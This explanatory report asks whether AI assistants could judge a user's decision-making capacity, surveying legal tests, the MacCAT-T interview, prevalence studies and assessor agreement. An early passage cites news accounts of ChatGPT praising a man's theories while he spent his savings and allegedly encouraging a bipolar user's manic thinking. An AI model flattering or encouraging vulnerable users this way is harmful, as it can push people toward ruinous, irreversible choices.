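# Can language models assess a user's decision-making capacity from conversation?

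## What decision-making capacity is and why an assistant might need to judge it

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Doctors check for it before they act on a patient's consent to an operation, and judges rule on it when people dispute where someone should live or who should manage their money. Until recently only humans made these judgements. People now consult AI assistants, general-purpose systems built on language models that converse with the public, about many of the same decisions.

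Suppose a user wants to cash in a pension and put the whole sum into a new business. The user asks an assistant which form to fill in and how to word the letter to the pension provider. Partway through, the user mentions not having slept for four nights, but nothing else in the conversation stands out.

A user who reports four nights without sleep may have a newborn baby or a deadline, or may be exaggerating. They may also be experiencing mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, typical of bipolar disorder, in which people sleep very little and sometimes spend large sums they later regret. Is this user able to make this decision tonight? If so, the pension is theirs to spend, and the assistant has no more reason to hold back than it would with anyone else. If not, the assistant would be helping them do something nearly irreversible that they aren't able to choose.

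The case is invented, but similar ones have reached the news. *'I applied to be pope'*, an AFP report published by eNCA, describes a man who spent his savings on things like a $10,000 telescope while ChatGPT helped with and praised his theories of the universe. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking.

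### The four abilities

Clinicians commonly break capacity into four abilities, following a model by the American researchers Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum. *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988) contains an early version, and Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients’ Competence to Consent to Treatment*, gives the patient's task under each heading. With a pension in place of a medical treatment, they look like this:

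- **Understanding** is being able to grasp the information relevant to the decision and say it back in one's own words. The user can explain that the withdrawal will probably bring a tax bill and that the money will not be there at retirement.
- **Appreciation** is recognising that the information applies to oneself and one's own situation. The user accepts that *this* business could fail, where someone without appreciation might recite the failure rate for new businesses and remain certain that it has no bearing on them.
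- **Reasoning** is comparing options and their consequences in a way that connects to the choice made. The user has thought about a loan or a smaller withdrawal and can say why cashing in everything seems better.
- **Expressing a choice** is stating a decision clearly and without unexplained reversals. The user says they want the full sum paid out, and still wants that twenty minutes later.

In the pension case, the abilities in doubt are probably appreciation and reasoning, since a person in a manic state may still be able to recite the tax rules. Appreciation is also the hardest ability to judge. Appelbaum names delusions and pathological distortion or denial as the most common causes of impaired appreciation, but most people who start businesses are more optimistic than the statistics warrant, and nobody thinks they all lack capacity. Gutheil and Bursztajn (1986), in *Clinicians' Guidelines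 for Assessing and Presenting Subtle Forms of Patient Incompetence*, warn that incapacity in mania can be subtle enough to deceive both the assessor and the court.

### The test in the Mental Capacity Act

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the legal test for capacity. A person is unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, cannot retain it, cannot use or weigh it in deciding, or cannot communicate the decision by any means. Any one of these inabilities is enough. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, and of not deciding. The Act also requires the inability to result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which may be temporary.

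The two lists have four items each but do not line up one to one.

| Mental Capacity Act | Four abilities | What failure might look like in the pension case |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Understanding | The user cannot follow even a simple account of what cashing in means |
| Retain | No separate ability | The user loses the explanation before finishing with the decision |
| Use or weigh | Appreciation and reasoning | The user can repeat the risks but believes they apply only to other people |
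| Communicate | Expressing a choice | The user swings between cashing in and keeping the pension, and cannot say why |

Courts apply the criteria less neatly than this. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* (Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 131 published judgments and sorted the reasons that judges and expert witnesses gave into nine types. Where a passage cited "use or weigh", the reason was most often appreciation (45%) or reasoning (32%). Where it cited "understand", the reason was appreciation (42%) about as often as the plain grasp of information (43%). In 42% of passages, the judges did not link their reasons to any statutory criterion.

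*Broad concepts and messy realities* (Kim, Kane and colleagues, 2021) proposes clearer boundaries between the criteria for capacity. It would limit "understand" to intellectual grasp and put appreciation entirely under "use or weigh". Unstable preferences would go under "communicate", because an assessor who hears two contradictory choices does not know which is the real one.

One objection is that this imports an American model into English law, since the Act's drafters deliberately left out the word "appreciation". Kim and colleagues reply that the courts rely on the idea anyway (it accounts for 41% of all passages), and that the Law Commission, whose work preceded the Act, had accepted that some people can understand information but be unable to believe it. The later *Mental Capacity Act (Northern Ireland) 2016* removes the doubt for that jurisdiction by expressly including in its test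 the ability to appreciate the relevance of the information.

"Use or weigh" is still the broader notion. Judges have also applied it to people who cannot imagine an unfamiliar option, cannot care about a consideration that matters, or cannot stop to think before acting. Critics of the four-abilities model have long complained that it is too cognitive and neglects emotions and values, and the pension case lends them some support. A user in a manic state might acknowledge every risk and still give it no weight. Only 24 of the 1,416 passages from the judgments concern impulsiveness, and Kane and colleagues think it needs more scrutiny. They add that it may show only in real decisions, when something in the setting stops a person from using what they know, so an interview could miss it.

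### Rules that govern every assessment

Assessors presume that an adult has capacity, and anyone who doubts it has to prove otherwise. In legal proceedings under the Act, that means showing that incapacity is more likely than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. Appelbaum would count people as incompetent only if their impairment puts them at the very bottom of the range of performance. The Act also requires that a person be given all practicable help to decide before anyone concludes that they cannot. If the user gets lost in a paragraph about pension tax but follows a plainer one, the user understands the information, and only needs to remember it for a short time. The user has not yet explained the tax consequences, but nobody has asked, so this does not show that the user is unable to.

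Capacity is also specific to a decision and a time. In *Capacity (Competence) and Incapacity*, a reference article for clinicians, Pope points out that a patient with fairly severe cognitive deficits may be able to decide about an intravenous line but not about joining a clinical trial. Fatigue and medication schedules can shift a person's capacity over a day, and it may return when intoxication, delirium or severe depression lifts. Our sleepless user might be able to decide whether to phone a friend but not what to do about the pension, and might be able to decide both by the weekend. An assistant's conclusion on Monday is therefore a poor guide to the same request on Friday.

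An unwise choice is not evidence of incapacity. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call the test "functional" because it concerns how a person decides. Appelbaum gives the example of a 75-year-old woman with a gangrenous foot who refuses amputation because she feels she has lived long enough and would rather die with her body intact. Her doctor suspects depression and growing confusion. Appelbaum would still treat her as competent if she shows the four abilities, though he would want her to perform relatively well on them because her life is at stake.

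Some commentators object to this "sliding scale", and it does seem to make a test of how someone decides depend partly on the outcome. Appelbaum defends it as sensible policy and says that, in many experts' judgement, it describes what courts actually do. One workable reading is that the stakes determine how much ability is required, but not how much the person has. Losing a whole pension is a serious consequence, so on this approach the user needs a firmer grasp of the decision than someone choosing a new phone.

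A diagnosis does not establish incapacity either. Appelbaum reports that roughly half of patients in hospital with acute schizophrenia have an impairment in at least one element of competence, compared with 20 to 25% of those admitted with depression, and that people with symptomatic bipolar disorder may resemble the schizophrenia group. So even if the user disclosed a diagnosis of bipolar disorder and was plainly unwell, all four abilities might be intact. The Act does not allow a finding of incapacity based merely on a condition, or on behaviour that invites unjustified assumptions. Four nights awake is a reason to look more closely at the user's capacity, but not enough to conclude that they lack it.

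Following a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, NHS England tells staff to establish first whether the person can make the decision, and to ask about an underlying impairment only if they cannot. A designer who works from the Act's official Code of Practice could get this order wrong. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*, nobody has revised the main Code since its publication in 2007, and professionals should depart from it where case law has superseded it. The newer order suits an assistant, which should not diagnose anyone but can at least ask what the user understands about the tax bill.

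### Competence, pressure and distress

Legal competence is a status, while capacity in the clinical sense is an ability. Pope explains that adults in the United States keep their legal capacity until a judge declares otherwise, and that health professionals cannot take it away. However, Appelbaum uses "competence" and "capacity" interchangeably because neither lawyers nor doctors keep them apart, and in England and Wales "capacity" covers both meanings. The specialist Court of Protection has the final say in disputes there, according to East Sussex County Council's *A guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2026).

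Voluntariness is a separate condition from capacity. On Appelbaum's account, valid consent needs a competent person, a free choice, and adequate disclosure of the options, risks and benefits. A user whose business partner is pressuring them to hand over the pension may have all four abilities and still not be choosing freely. In practice, capacity and voluntariness are hard to separate. Kane and colleagues began with a tenth category, vulnerability to other people's influence, but dropped it because its relation to the legal doctrine of undue influence was too complicated.

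Vulnerability, in the ordinary sense of being easier to harm or exploit, is also different from incapacity. A lonely or recently bereaved person may be an easy target for a bad investment and still be able to decide whether to make it. A distressed person may also be able to decide. *Beyond Cognition*, a paper on mood and consent, treats some emotion in a decision as normal and perhaps desirable. It identifies the problem as affective disorder, which can distort the meaning and weight a patient gives to risks and benefits. A user who cries while typing has shown that the decision matters to them, which is, if anything, slight evidence of capacity.

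### What turns on the judgement

An assistant's view of the user's capacity can affect what it says, how much it helps, and whether it alerts anyone. If it has no doubts, it explains the form and drafts the letter, perhaps with a line about tax. If it has doubts, it might ask about the plan, mention the lack of sleep, suggest waiting a week, or decline to write the letter. Developers' rules limit these options.

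Alerts are the rarest of the three and, so far, narrow in scope. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user nominate another adult, whom the company may notify if the user seems to be in danger. Automated systems flag the conversation, and trained staff review it before the company sends a notice. The feature covers only self-harm, so it would not alert anyone if a user were about to withdraw their entire pension.

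An assistant has no legal power to declare anyone incapable. Even a physician who finds that a patient lacks clinical capacity often cannot override the patient's stated preference without going to court. The user can close the chat and phone the pension provider, who will treat them as a competent adult. The assistant decides only how it will respond, though that can matter a good deal to someone who relies on it to complete paperwork.

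### Measuring accuracy and agreement

An assistant can wrongly treat a capable user as incapable (a false positive) and obstruct an adult's lawful choice, or miss a real incapacity (a false negative) and help with a ruinous letter. To count these errors, researchers need a reference standard, the judgement they treat as correct, which usually comes from an expert panel.

Suppose a panel finds that 20 of 100 people lack capacity. A test flags 18 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 who have capacity.

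- **Sensitivity** is the share of people lacking capacity whom the test flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of capable people whom it does not flag: 72 of 80, also 90%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who really do lack capacity: 18 of 26, or about 69%. Unlike the other two, it falls as incapacity becomes rarer in the group, even if the test itself stays the same.

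All three assume that the reference standard is right. Where no one can be sure of that, researchers often ask instead whether assessors agree with each other, and the usual measure is **kappa**, the agreement between raters beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that two raters agree only as often as chance predicts, and a kappa of 1 means that they agree perfectly. For example, two raters might assess the same 100 people, agree on 80 of them, and each judge 20 incapable. If they had assigned those verdicts at random, both would say "incapable" 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time and both would say "capable" 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

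The chance-corrected figure of 0.375 is more informative here than the raters' agreement on 80 people in 100. Each rater judges 20 people incapable, but they agree on only 10 of these verdicts. Someone whom one rater judges incapable therefore has an even chance of being judged capable by the other.

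## How clinicians carry out a capacity assessment

### Before the questions

Doctors assess capacity implicitly all the time. When a patient listens, asks a sensible question and agrees to the operation, the doctor continues to presume capacity. Appelbaum regards this check as part of every conversation between doctor and patient, and reserves explicit assessment for cases where something raises doubt, such as that of the woman who refuses amputation.

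Clinicians notice refusals because they disrupt the treatment plan, so they may never question the capacity of a patient who agrees to everything. Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues (2013), in *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, note that apathy can lead people with long-standing psychosis to agree to whatever their clinicians propose, whether or not they have the capacity to consent. Appelbaum cites a study of 302 medical inpatients in which as many as 48% were incompetent to consent, but their treating teams had identified only about a quarter of these patients.

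When a patient's capacity is in doubt, the assessor first deals with anything that could make a capable person look incapable. The patient may need a hearing aid or an interpreter. Fever, low oxygen and sedation can impair thinking, and doctors can often correct them. If fear is interfering, Appelbaum suggests bringing in a friend or adviser the patient trusts.

The evidence for some of this help is weak. For *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, Kato, Matsuoka and colleagues (2021) interviewed 76 outpatients about a drug they were due to start. Patients with anxiety averaged 1.9 out of 4 for appreciation, against 2.9 for the others. This makes reassurance worth trying, but does not show that calming a patient raises the score. For *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026) showed 14 of their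 30 patients a brain scan, a diagram of the drug's effect and the medicine box. These patients did no better than the other 16, and their average for understanding was slightly lower (4.85 against 5.27 out of 6). The groups were too small to rule out a benefit, and the researchers suspect that the scan and diagram were hard to follow even with an explanation.

The next step is disclosure of the condition, the proposed treatment and its purpose, the alternatives, and what may happen without treatment. Assessors cannot assume that somebody has already explained this, so Appelbaum advises having the treating doctor go through it again while the assessor listens, or having the assessor do it. Otherwise the patient may fail the assessment for not repeating something that nobody told them. Patients should generally know what the interview is for, though the assessor does not need their explicit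 consent to hold it.

### The MacCAT-T interview

Some assessors work from a list of questions and their own judgement. Others use a published instrument, most often the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T). *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging* (Mather, Ece and colleagues, 2025) found it in 22 recent articles, more than any other measure of this ability. It takes 15 to 20 minutes according to Bilanakis and colleagues, and 20 to 25 according to *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*. A trained examiner normally conducts it face to face, but *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer* reports conducting it by telephone.

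The interview is semi-structured. Its topics and rating rules are fixed, but the assessor fills in the patient's condition and options beforehand and asks follow-up questions when an answer is unclear.

| Ability | Typical prompts | Items, each rated 0, 1 or 2 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Can you tell me in your own words what is wrong, what the treatment is, and what good or harm it could do? | The condition; the treatment; its benefits and risks | 0–6 |
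| Appreciation | Do you think this is what is wrong with you? Could the treatment help you? Why do you think so? | The condition; the treatment | 0–4 |
| Reasoning | How did you decide? Why is this option better than the other? How would it affect your daily life? | Mentions a consequence; compares options; works out everyday effects; makes a choice that follows from the reasons given | 0–8 |
| Expressing a choice | What have you decided? | The choice | 0–2 |

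A score of 2 means the answer is adequate, 1 means it is partly sufficient, and 0 means it is insufficient. To score understanding, the assessor rates how well the patient understands each disclosed fact and averages the ratings, so scores are often fractions. Clinicians call the method teach-back because the patient explains the information in their own words to show whether they understand it. If the answer falls short, the assessor explains the information and asks again. Standards can also vary with the treatment. The original form requires two risks for full marks on benefits and risks, but the trial protocol *Optimized Informed Consent for Psychotherapy* requires only one because the risks of psychotherapy are so varied.

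The appreciation score depends on the patient's reasons, so a patient can say that the treatment would not help and still get a full score. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* (Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, 2013) explains that the assessor checks whether the answer rests on a delusion or a serious distortion of reality. A note in the scoring rules also allows a 0 when extremes of mood, such as mania or severe depression, strongly influence a patient's failure to see any possible benefit. Hindmarch and colleagues find the rules vague about how depression has this effect, and think the tool probably captures what matters in schizophrenia better than what matters in depression.

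### One interview, scored

Suppose a 67-year-old woman is in hospital with severe depression. A heart trace shows atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can let clots form in the heart and cause a stroke. Her doctor recommends an anticoagulant, a tablet that makes clots less likely but bleeding more likely, and she refuses it. The assessor explains the condition, the tablet and the option of not taking it, and then asks the questions.

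| Item | What she says | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding: condition | Gets three of four facts right, but even after a second explanation insists that she would always feel an irregular heartbeat | 1.5 |
| Understanding: treatment | Describes the tablet, how often to take it and what it does | 2 |
| Understanding: benefits and risks | Names fewer strokes, heavier bleeding and bruising | 2 |
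| Appreciation: condition | "It's my heart. They showed me the trace." | 2 |
| Appreciation: treatment | "It works for other people. I'm being punished, and the stroke will come whatever I take." | 0 |
| Reasoning: consequences | Says that without the tablet she might have a stroke | 2 |
| Reasoning: comparison | Sets the risk of bleeding against the risk of a stroke | 2 |
| Reasoning: everyday effects | Mentions cuts while gardening, but cannot say how a stroke would change her life | 1 |
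| Reasoning: consistency | Refuses because she believes the tablet cannot help her | 2 |
| Choice | "No tablets." She says the same at the end. | 2 |

Her subscale scores are 5.5 for understanding, 2 for appreciation, 7 for reasoning and 2 for choice. She loses two points on a single appreciation item, for a belief that looks like a symptom of her depression. If she had said the tablet would probably do little for her because her cousin had a stroke while taking one, the assessor might have thought her mistaken but still given her a 2. She gets full marks for consistency because that item tests whether her choice follows from her reasons, and her refusal does follow from her belief, even if the belief is a delusion.

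### From scores to a judgement

Her scores add up to 16.5 out of 20, which looks respectable. Another patient might score 4.5 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 6 for reasoning and 2 for choice, and also reach 16.5. The second patient is vague about details but accepts that they are ill and that the treatment might help. The first has a good grasp of nearly everything except the one point her refusal depends on. Bilanakis and colleagues say researchers probably avoid a total because a low score on one ability may suggest incapacity, and high scores on the others would hide it in a total. The psychotherapy protocol includes a total anyway, which is less of a problem when comparing group averages in a trial than when deciding about one person.

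*Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* divides an assessment into two stages. The assessor first measures the patient's abilities, then judges whether they are sufficient for this decision, given its risks and benefits. If the required level of ability rises with the stakes, no single cut-off can be right for both a flu jab and open-heart surgery, which explains why the tool has none. Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, list the absence of a direct verdict among the tool's limitations. It is inconvenient, but with a cut-off, whoever set it would be making the judgement instead of the assessor.

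The assessor also needs collateral information, meaning facts from outside the interview, which can come from relatives, nurses, records or earlier contact with the person. If the woman's daughter says that her mother has always talked about divine punishment, the belief may be part of her religion, but if it appeared along with the depression, it is more likely to be a symptom.

Without such a history, the assessor would probably conclude that she cannot make this decision at present. Appelbaum recommends at least two evaluations at different times, where possible, before a finding of incapacity. Mental states fluctuate, and the finding takes away a person's right to decide. Her doctors can treat the depression and reassess her capacity, weighing the delay against the risk of a stroke. Hindmarch and colleagues report a study that reassessed psychiatric inpatients after a month of treatment.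 The odds of regaining capacity were about five times as high for patients with depression as for those with schizophrenia and related disorders, although only 16 patients had depression. If incapacity persists, doctors turn to an advance directive or a substitute decision-maker, often a relative. In an emergency, they can treat on the presumption that a reasonable person would have consented.

### What happens when researchers impose a cut-off

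Researchers often need to sort people into two groups, so they set a cut-off score even though the instrument has none. In the Alzheimer's study above, 37 people with mild to moderate disease considered whether to join a hypothetical, fairly low-risk drug trial. They and 15 caregivers of similar age took the research version of the MacArthur interview. The researchers then set cut-offs in two ways.

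The first method used norms: anyone more than two standard deviations below the caregivers' average on an ability counted as incapable. By this rule, 31 of the 37 patients (84%) failed at least one ability. For the second method, three psychiatrists listened to 18 of the recorded interviews and judged whether each person could consent. The researchers chose the cut-offs that best matched these judgements and applied them to all 37 patients, of whom 23 (62%) failed at least one ability. Both methods used the same answers, so the choice of method alone changed the result for eight patients.

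The norm-based rule was probably stricter because the caregivers found the interview so easy. Thirteen of the 15 had perfect scores for appreciation, and 13 did for reasoning. When scores vary so little, a person can fall two standard deviations below the average by making a few small mistakes. The rule identifies people who do worse than healthy caregivers, but they may still be able to decide about a low-risk trial. The expert-based cut-offs assess capacity more directly, but the psychiatrists who judged it heard only one audio recording per person and did not always agree. Two of the ten people they considered capable scored below even the appreciation cut-off that best fitted their judgements.

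In *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients*, Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues (2023) applied cut-offs of 5 for understanding, 3 for appreciation and 6 for reasoning to the MacCAT-T scores of 60 inpatients with depression. They classed 60% as impaired in understanding, 30% in appreciation and 53% in reasoning. The understanding cut-off looks severe. Vossberg and colleagues' healthy controls averaged 5.5 with a standard deviation of 0.54, so some of them would presumably have failed it too, although their interview was about a different illness. Of the two invented patients above, the first would fail the appreciation cut-off and the second would fail the understanding cut-off.

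In another sample of 35 inpatients with depression, described by Hindmarch and colleagues, the share counted as impaired ranged from 2.9% to 20% depending on how the researchers combined their cut-offs. A percentage of "incapable" patients therefore means little unless readers know the rule used to classify them. The patients' physicians thought only one lacked capacity.

### Other instruments

*Capacity to Consent to Clinical Research* compares 15 instruments for treatment decisions, nine of which appear to cover all four abilities. Seven of the 15, including the MacCAT-T and the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, focus on the decision the patient actually faces. The other eight use preset material. In the Capacity to Consent to Treatment Instrument, for example, the patient imagines having a brain tumour or a blocked heart vessel.

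A preset story gives every patient the same test, which makes their results easier to compare. But capacity is specific to each decision, and Kato and colleagues warn that people with dementia may struggle to imagine themselves in an invented situation or may come to believe that they have the illness described. Instruments that use real decisions require someone to write the disclosure and decide which answers are acceptable, and the comparison found no published data on whether two people preparing the same interview would produce equivalent versions.

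Di Fazio and colleagues designed their scale to give Italian courts a general indication of capacity, rather than to assess capacity for a single decision. Its questions are about how patients usually behave when they have a health problem. A general indication may help a judge decide what support someone needs, but it is harder to reconcile with the principle that a person can be capable of making one decision and not another.

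All of these tools come from medicine and may not work elsewhere. Kupsch, Gather and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of decisional capacity*, reviewed 23 instruments to see whether any would suit requests for assisted suicide, which in some countries may come from people who are not ill. They analysed in detail five that cover all four abilities and can address the decision at hand. All five assume a choice about treatment, and most also assume that the person is ill. The MacCAT-T, for instance, rates whether patients acknowledge their disorder, which does not apply to someone without one. The researchers concluded that none of the instruments could be used for this purpose without limitations or changes.

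This finding partly reflects the search, since Kupsch and colleagues excluded instruments designed for non-medical decisions. Mather and colleagues describe one such instrument, the Short Portable Assessment of Capacity for Everyday Decision Making, a short interview that presents an everyday problem with two possible solutions. Vossberg and colleagues mention another for financial capacity. Some questions from the medical instruments would also transfer to non-medical decisions better than others. Kupsch and colleagues found that some instruments test appreciation by asking whether patients acknowledge their illness, while others ask whether they can foresee the consequences of their decision. A person cashing in a pension could answer only the second kind. The Swiss U-Doc, one of the five, has items that assessors can adapt to non-medical decisions. It also covers emotions, values and outside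 pressure, and includes a reminder for assessors to examine their own biases.

### How often patients lack capacity, and how often clinicians notice

The broadest estimate of how common incapacity is in general medicine comes from *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* (2011), a JAMA review of 43 studies of adults without severe mental illness. It found incapacity in 2.8% of healthy older controls and 26% of medical inpatients. Without a formal instrument, clinicians recognised only 42% of the patients who lacked capacity, but when they judged someone incapable, they were usually right.

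The review expresses this second result as a positive likelihood ratio of 7.9. The ratio compares how often a verdict of incapacity falls on people who lack capacity with how often it falls on people who have it:

positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

To use the likelihood ratio of 7.9, one converts the starting probability of incapacity into odds and multiplies them by the ratio. For a medical inpatient, a 26% chance of incapacity means odds of 26 to 74, or about 0.35. Multiplying by 7.9 gives odds of about 2.8, so a clinician's verdict of incapacity raises the probability from 26% to about 74%.

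The absence of such a verdict is much less informative. If clinicians miss 58% of cases, an inpatient about whom they have no concerns still has roughly an 18% chance of lacking capacity, on these pooled figures. The Aid to Capacity Evaluation is better at ruling out incapacity. Its positive likelihood ratio is 8.5, hardly above the clinicians' own, but its negative likelihood ratio, the corresponding multiplier for people who pass, is 0.21, which would lower a 26% chance of incapacity to about 7%. The main benefit of a structured interview may therefore be finding people whom clinicians overlook. The review calls this instrument the best available to physicians, partly because its validation study was the largest and it is free online with a training module. The Hopkins Competency Assessment Test has a far higher positive ratio of 54, but the confidence interval runs from 3.5 to 846.

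A general cognitive test is a poor substitute for a capacity assessment. The Mini-Mental State Examination scores memory, attention and similar functions out of 30. In the review, patients who scored below 20 were considerably more likely to lack capacity, and those who scored above 24 were much less likely to. A score from 20 to 24 made almost no difference to the likelihood, and doctors are most likely to be unsure about patients in this range.

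Rates also vary widely by diagnosis. The figures below are not strictly comparable because some are based on clinical judgements and others on low scores.

| Group | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy older controls | 2.8% lacked capacity | *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* |
| Medical inpatients | 26% lacked capacity | *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* |
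| Inpatients with depression | 22 of 92 (24%) impaired on at least one ability | Hindmarch and colleagues |
| Inpatients with depression, another sample | 31% of 67 lacked capacity | Hindmarch and colleagues |
| People with mild to moderate dementia | More than half may be impaired | Appelbaum |
| People with more severe dementia | All lacked capacity | Appelbaum |

The 92 inpatients with depression took forerunners of the MacCAT-T, which tested understanding, appreciation and reasoning. Although all were ill enough to be in hospital, 70 showed no impairment on any of the three. Half of the other 22 had trouble with appreciation. These 22 may still have had capacity, because a low score is not itself a judgement of incapacity.

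Many people with schizophrenia do well too. *The MacCAT-T* (1997), which introduced the instrument, compared 40 recently hospitalised patients who had schizophrenia or the related schizoaffective disorder with 40 people from the community. The patients did worse on average in understanding and reasoning, but many matched the community group. According to Bilanakis and colleagues, 78% of the patients in that study got full marks for appreciation, against 38.5% of their own Greek psychiatric inpatients. They suggest that the difference may be due to timing, because the Greek patients were interviewed within 72 hours of admission, while the original patients had been in hospital for about four days on average and may already have been responding to treatment.

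People with Alzheimer's disease can still be able to state a choice after they have lost the understanding behind it. Kato and colleagues' patients averaged 1.8 out of 2 for expressing a choice but only 0.7 out of 2 for understanding the drug's benefits and risks. An assessor who asked only what they wanted would have heard a clear answer from most of them and had little reason to doubt their capacity.

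## How far trained assessors agree with each other

An estimate that 26% of medical inpatients lack capacity depends on who assessed them. Other assessors might have reached a similar percentage but picked out different patients. Researchers check for this by having several assessors judge the same people, and agreement ranges from almost perfect to little better than chance.

### Agreement on scores

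Assessors agree very closely when they score the same answers. Bilanakis and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 39 inpatients on the MacCAT-T. One psychiatrist interviewed each patient and the other two rated the recording. Their intraclass correlations, which measure how closely numerical ratings match (1 means they are identical), were at least 0.96 for all four abilities. *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024) collected ten studies that reported on agreement, and in eight of them the figure was 0.85 or above. According to *Capacity to Consent to Clinical Research*, psychometricians usually want a reliability of at least 0.80 before clinicians base decisions on an instrument, and most of these results meet that standard.

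Assessors who give similar scores can still reach different verdicts on capacity. Marcó-García and colleagues describe 215 inpatients in Ireland, of whom 1.86% lacked capacity if the cutoff was a total MacCAT-T score below 2, but 34.9% did under Irish legal criteria. Two assessors could therefore agree on every score in this group and reach opposite verdicts on about 70 patients if one used the cutoff and the other used the legal criteria.

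### Interviewing the patient

Most studies of agreement use a single recorded interview. In practice, a second assessor would interview the patient again, ask slightly different questions and perhaps find the patient in a different state. Researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London tested agreement across separate interviews with 55 newly admitted psychiatric patients. They knew of no earlier study that had done this for judgments of capacity.

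Two research interviewers saw each patient separately, one to seven days apart. Each learned about the patient's history and treatment beforehand, used the MacCAT-T alongside an ordinary clinical interview, and then judged whether the patient could decide about their main psychiatric medication. Neither interviewer knew the other's verdict. One judged 24 patients incapable and the other 25, and they agreed in 91% of cases (kappa 0.82). These figures imply that both judged the same 22 patients incapable.

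The interviewers agreed less on scores than on verdicts. Kappa for the scores was 0.71 for appreciation, 0.65 for understanding, 0.54 for reasoning and 0.33 for expressing a choice. The researchers think the clinical interview helped the interviewers agree on verdicts, because it let both consider context that the scores leave out. Agreement on verdicts may also have been higher because two assessors can score a patient's reasoning at 2 and 4 out of 8 and still agree that the patient lacks capacity.

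The kappa of 0.82 probably overstates how well two assessors would agree on an ordinary ward, because the interviewers were working on the same project with the same instrument. When the researchers asked a member of the patient's own clinical team, usually a nurse, to judge capacity, the average kappa with the interviewers was 0.51. The Jury Expert similarly notes that evaluators of competence to stand trial, a different legal capacity, tend to agree strongly in artificial research conditions, and that this may not carry over to routine work. In the Maudsley study, only 55 of the 127 patients whom the researchers approached finished both interviews. Ten of the others were too disturbed to take part or unable to agree to it. Many of those ten were probably easy to judge, so including them might have raised agreement.

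Without a structured tool, assessors may agree much less. Di Fazio and colleagues had five specialists interview 34 outpatients with schizophrenia however they liked and rate each ability from 0 to 100. The specialists were a psychiatrist, a forensic psychiatrist, a geriatrician, an anaesthetist and a medico-legal doctor. The correlations between pairs of specialists ranged from −0.01, for expressing a choice, to 0.65, for reasoning. Unlike kappa, correlation ignores constant differences between raters, so the scores of a specialist who always gave 20 points less than a colleague would still correlate perfectly with the colleague's.

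Di Fazio and colleagues conclude that clinical judgement alone is not fully reliable, but their study design may exaggerate the disagreement between assessors. Each specialist invented a scenario from their own field, so the anaesthetist and the psychiatrist asked about different decisions, and a patient may have had more capacity for one decision than for the other. The medico-legal doctor also belonged to the pair with the lowest correlation for all four abilities, so a single unusual assessor accounts for the lowest figure in each range. Even so, the highest correlation between any two assessors was only 0.65.

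### Watching a video

Marson and colleagues (1997), in *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease*, filmed 45 older adults answering standard questions about consent to treatment. Sixteen were healthy and 29 had mild Alzheimer's disease. Five physicians with experience of assessing people with dementia watched the videos without knowing who had a diagnosis. Their agreement was 98% for the healthy adults but only 56% for the patients. Kappa for the patients was 0.14, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and seven of the ten possible pairs of physicians differed significantly. (The published kappa for the healthy adults is 1.00, which cannot be exact if agreement was 98%.)

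Kappa depends on who is in the videos as well as on the physicians' skill. Suppose two assessors always agree about clear cases and toss a coin over each borderline case. If half of the clear cases have capacity, chance agreement is 50%. When 80 people in 100 are clear cases, the assessors agree on all 80 and on half of the other 20, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. When only 20 are clear cases, they agree on 60 people and kappa drops to 0.20, although they are just as skilled. Mild Alzheimer's disease probably produces many borderline cases, and a psychiatric admission ward probably has more clear ones.

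In *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency* (2000), Marson and colleagues gave physicians clearer criteria. Five physicians watched videos of 21 people with Alzheimer's disease and 10 healthy older adults responding to the imaginary brain tumour and heart problem in the Capacity to Consent to Treatment Instrument. They judged each person under five separate legal standards before giving their own verdict. For the patients, agreement on the physicians' own verdicts was 76%, with a kappa of 0.48, much higher than the earlier kappa of 0.14.

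Of the separate standards, physicians agreed most often on whether patients could express a choice (84%) and least often on whether they appreciated its consequences (67%). The researchers report significant agreement beyond chance for understanding (kappa 0.57) and for giving rational reasons (0.39). They do not report it for expressing a choice, presumably because most patients could state one and the physicians would often have agreed by chance.

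Marson and colleagues suggest that knowing the legal standards makes physicians more consistent. That is plausible, but 11 of the 21 patients in the later study had moderate disease, while all 29 in the earlier study had mild disease. A larger share of clear cases would have raised kappa even if the standards made no difference.

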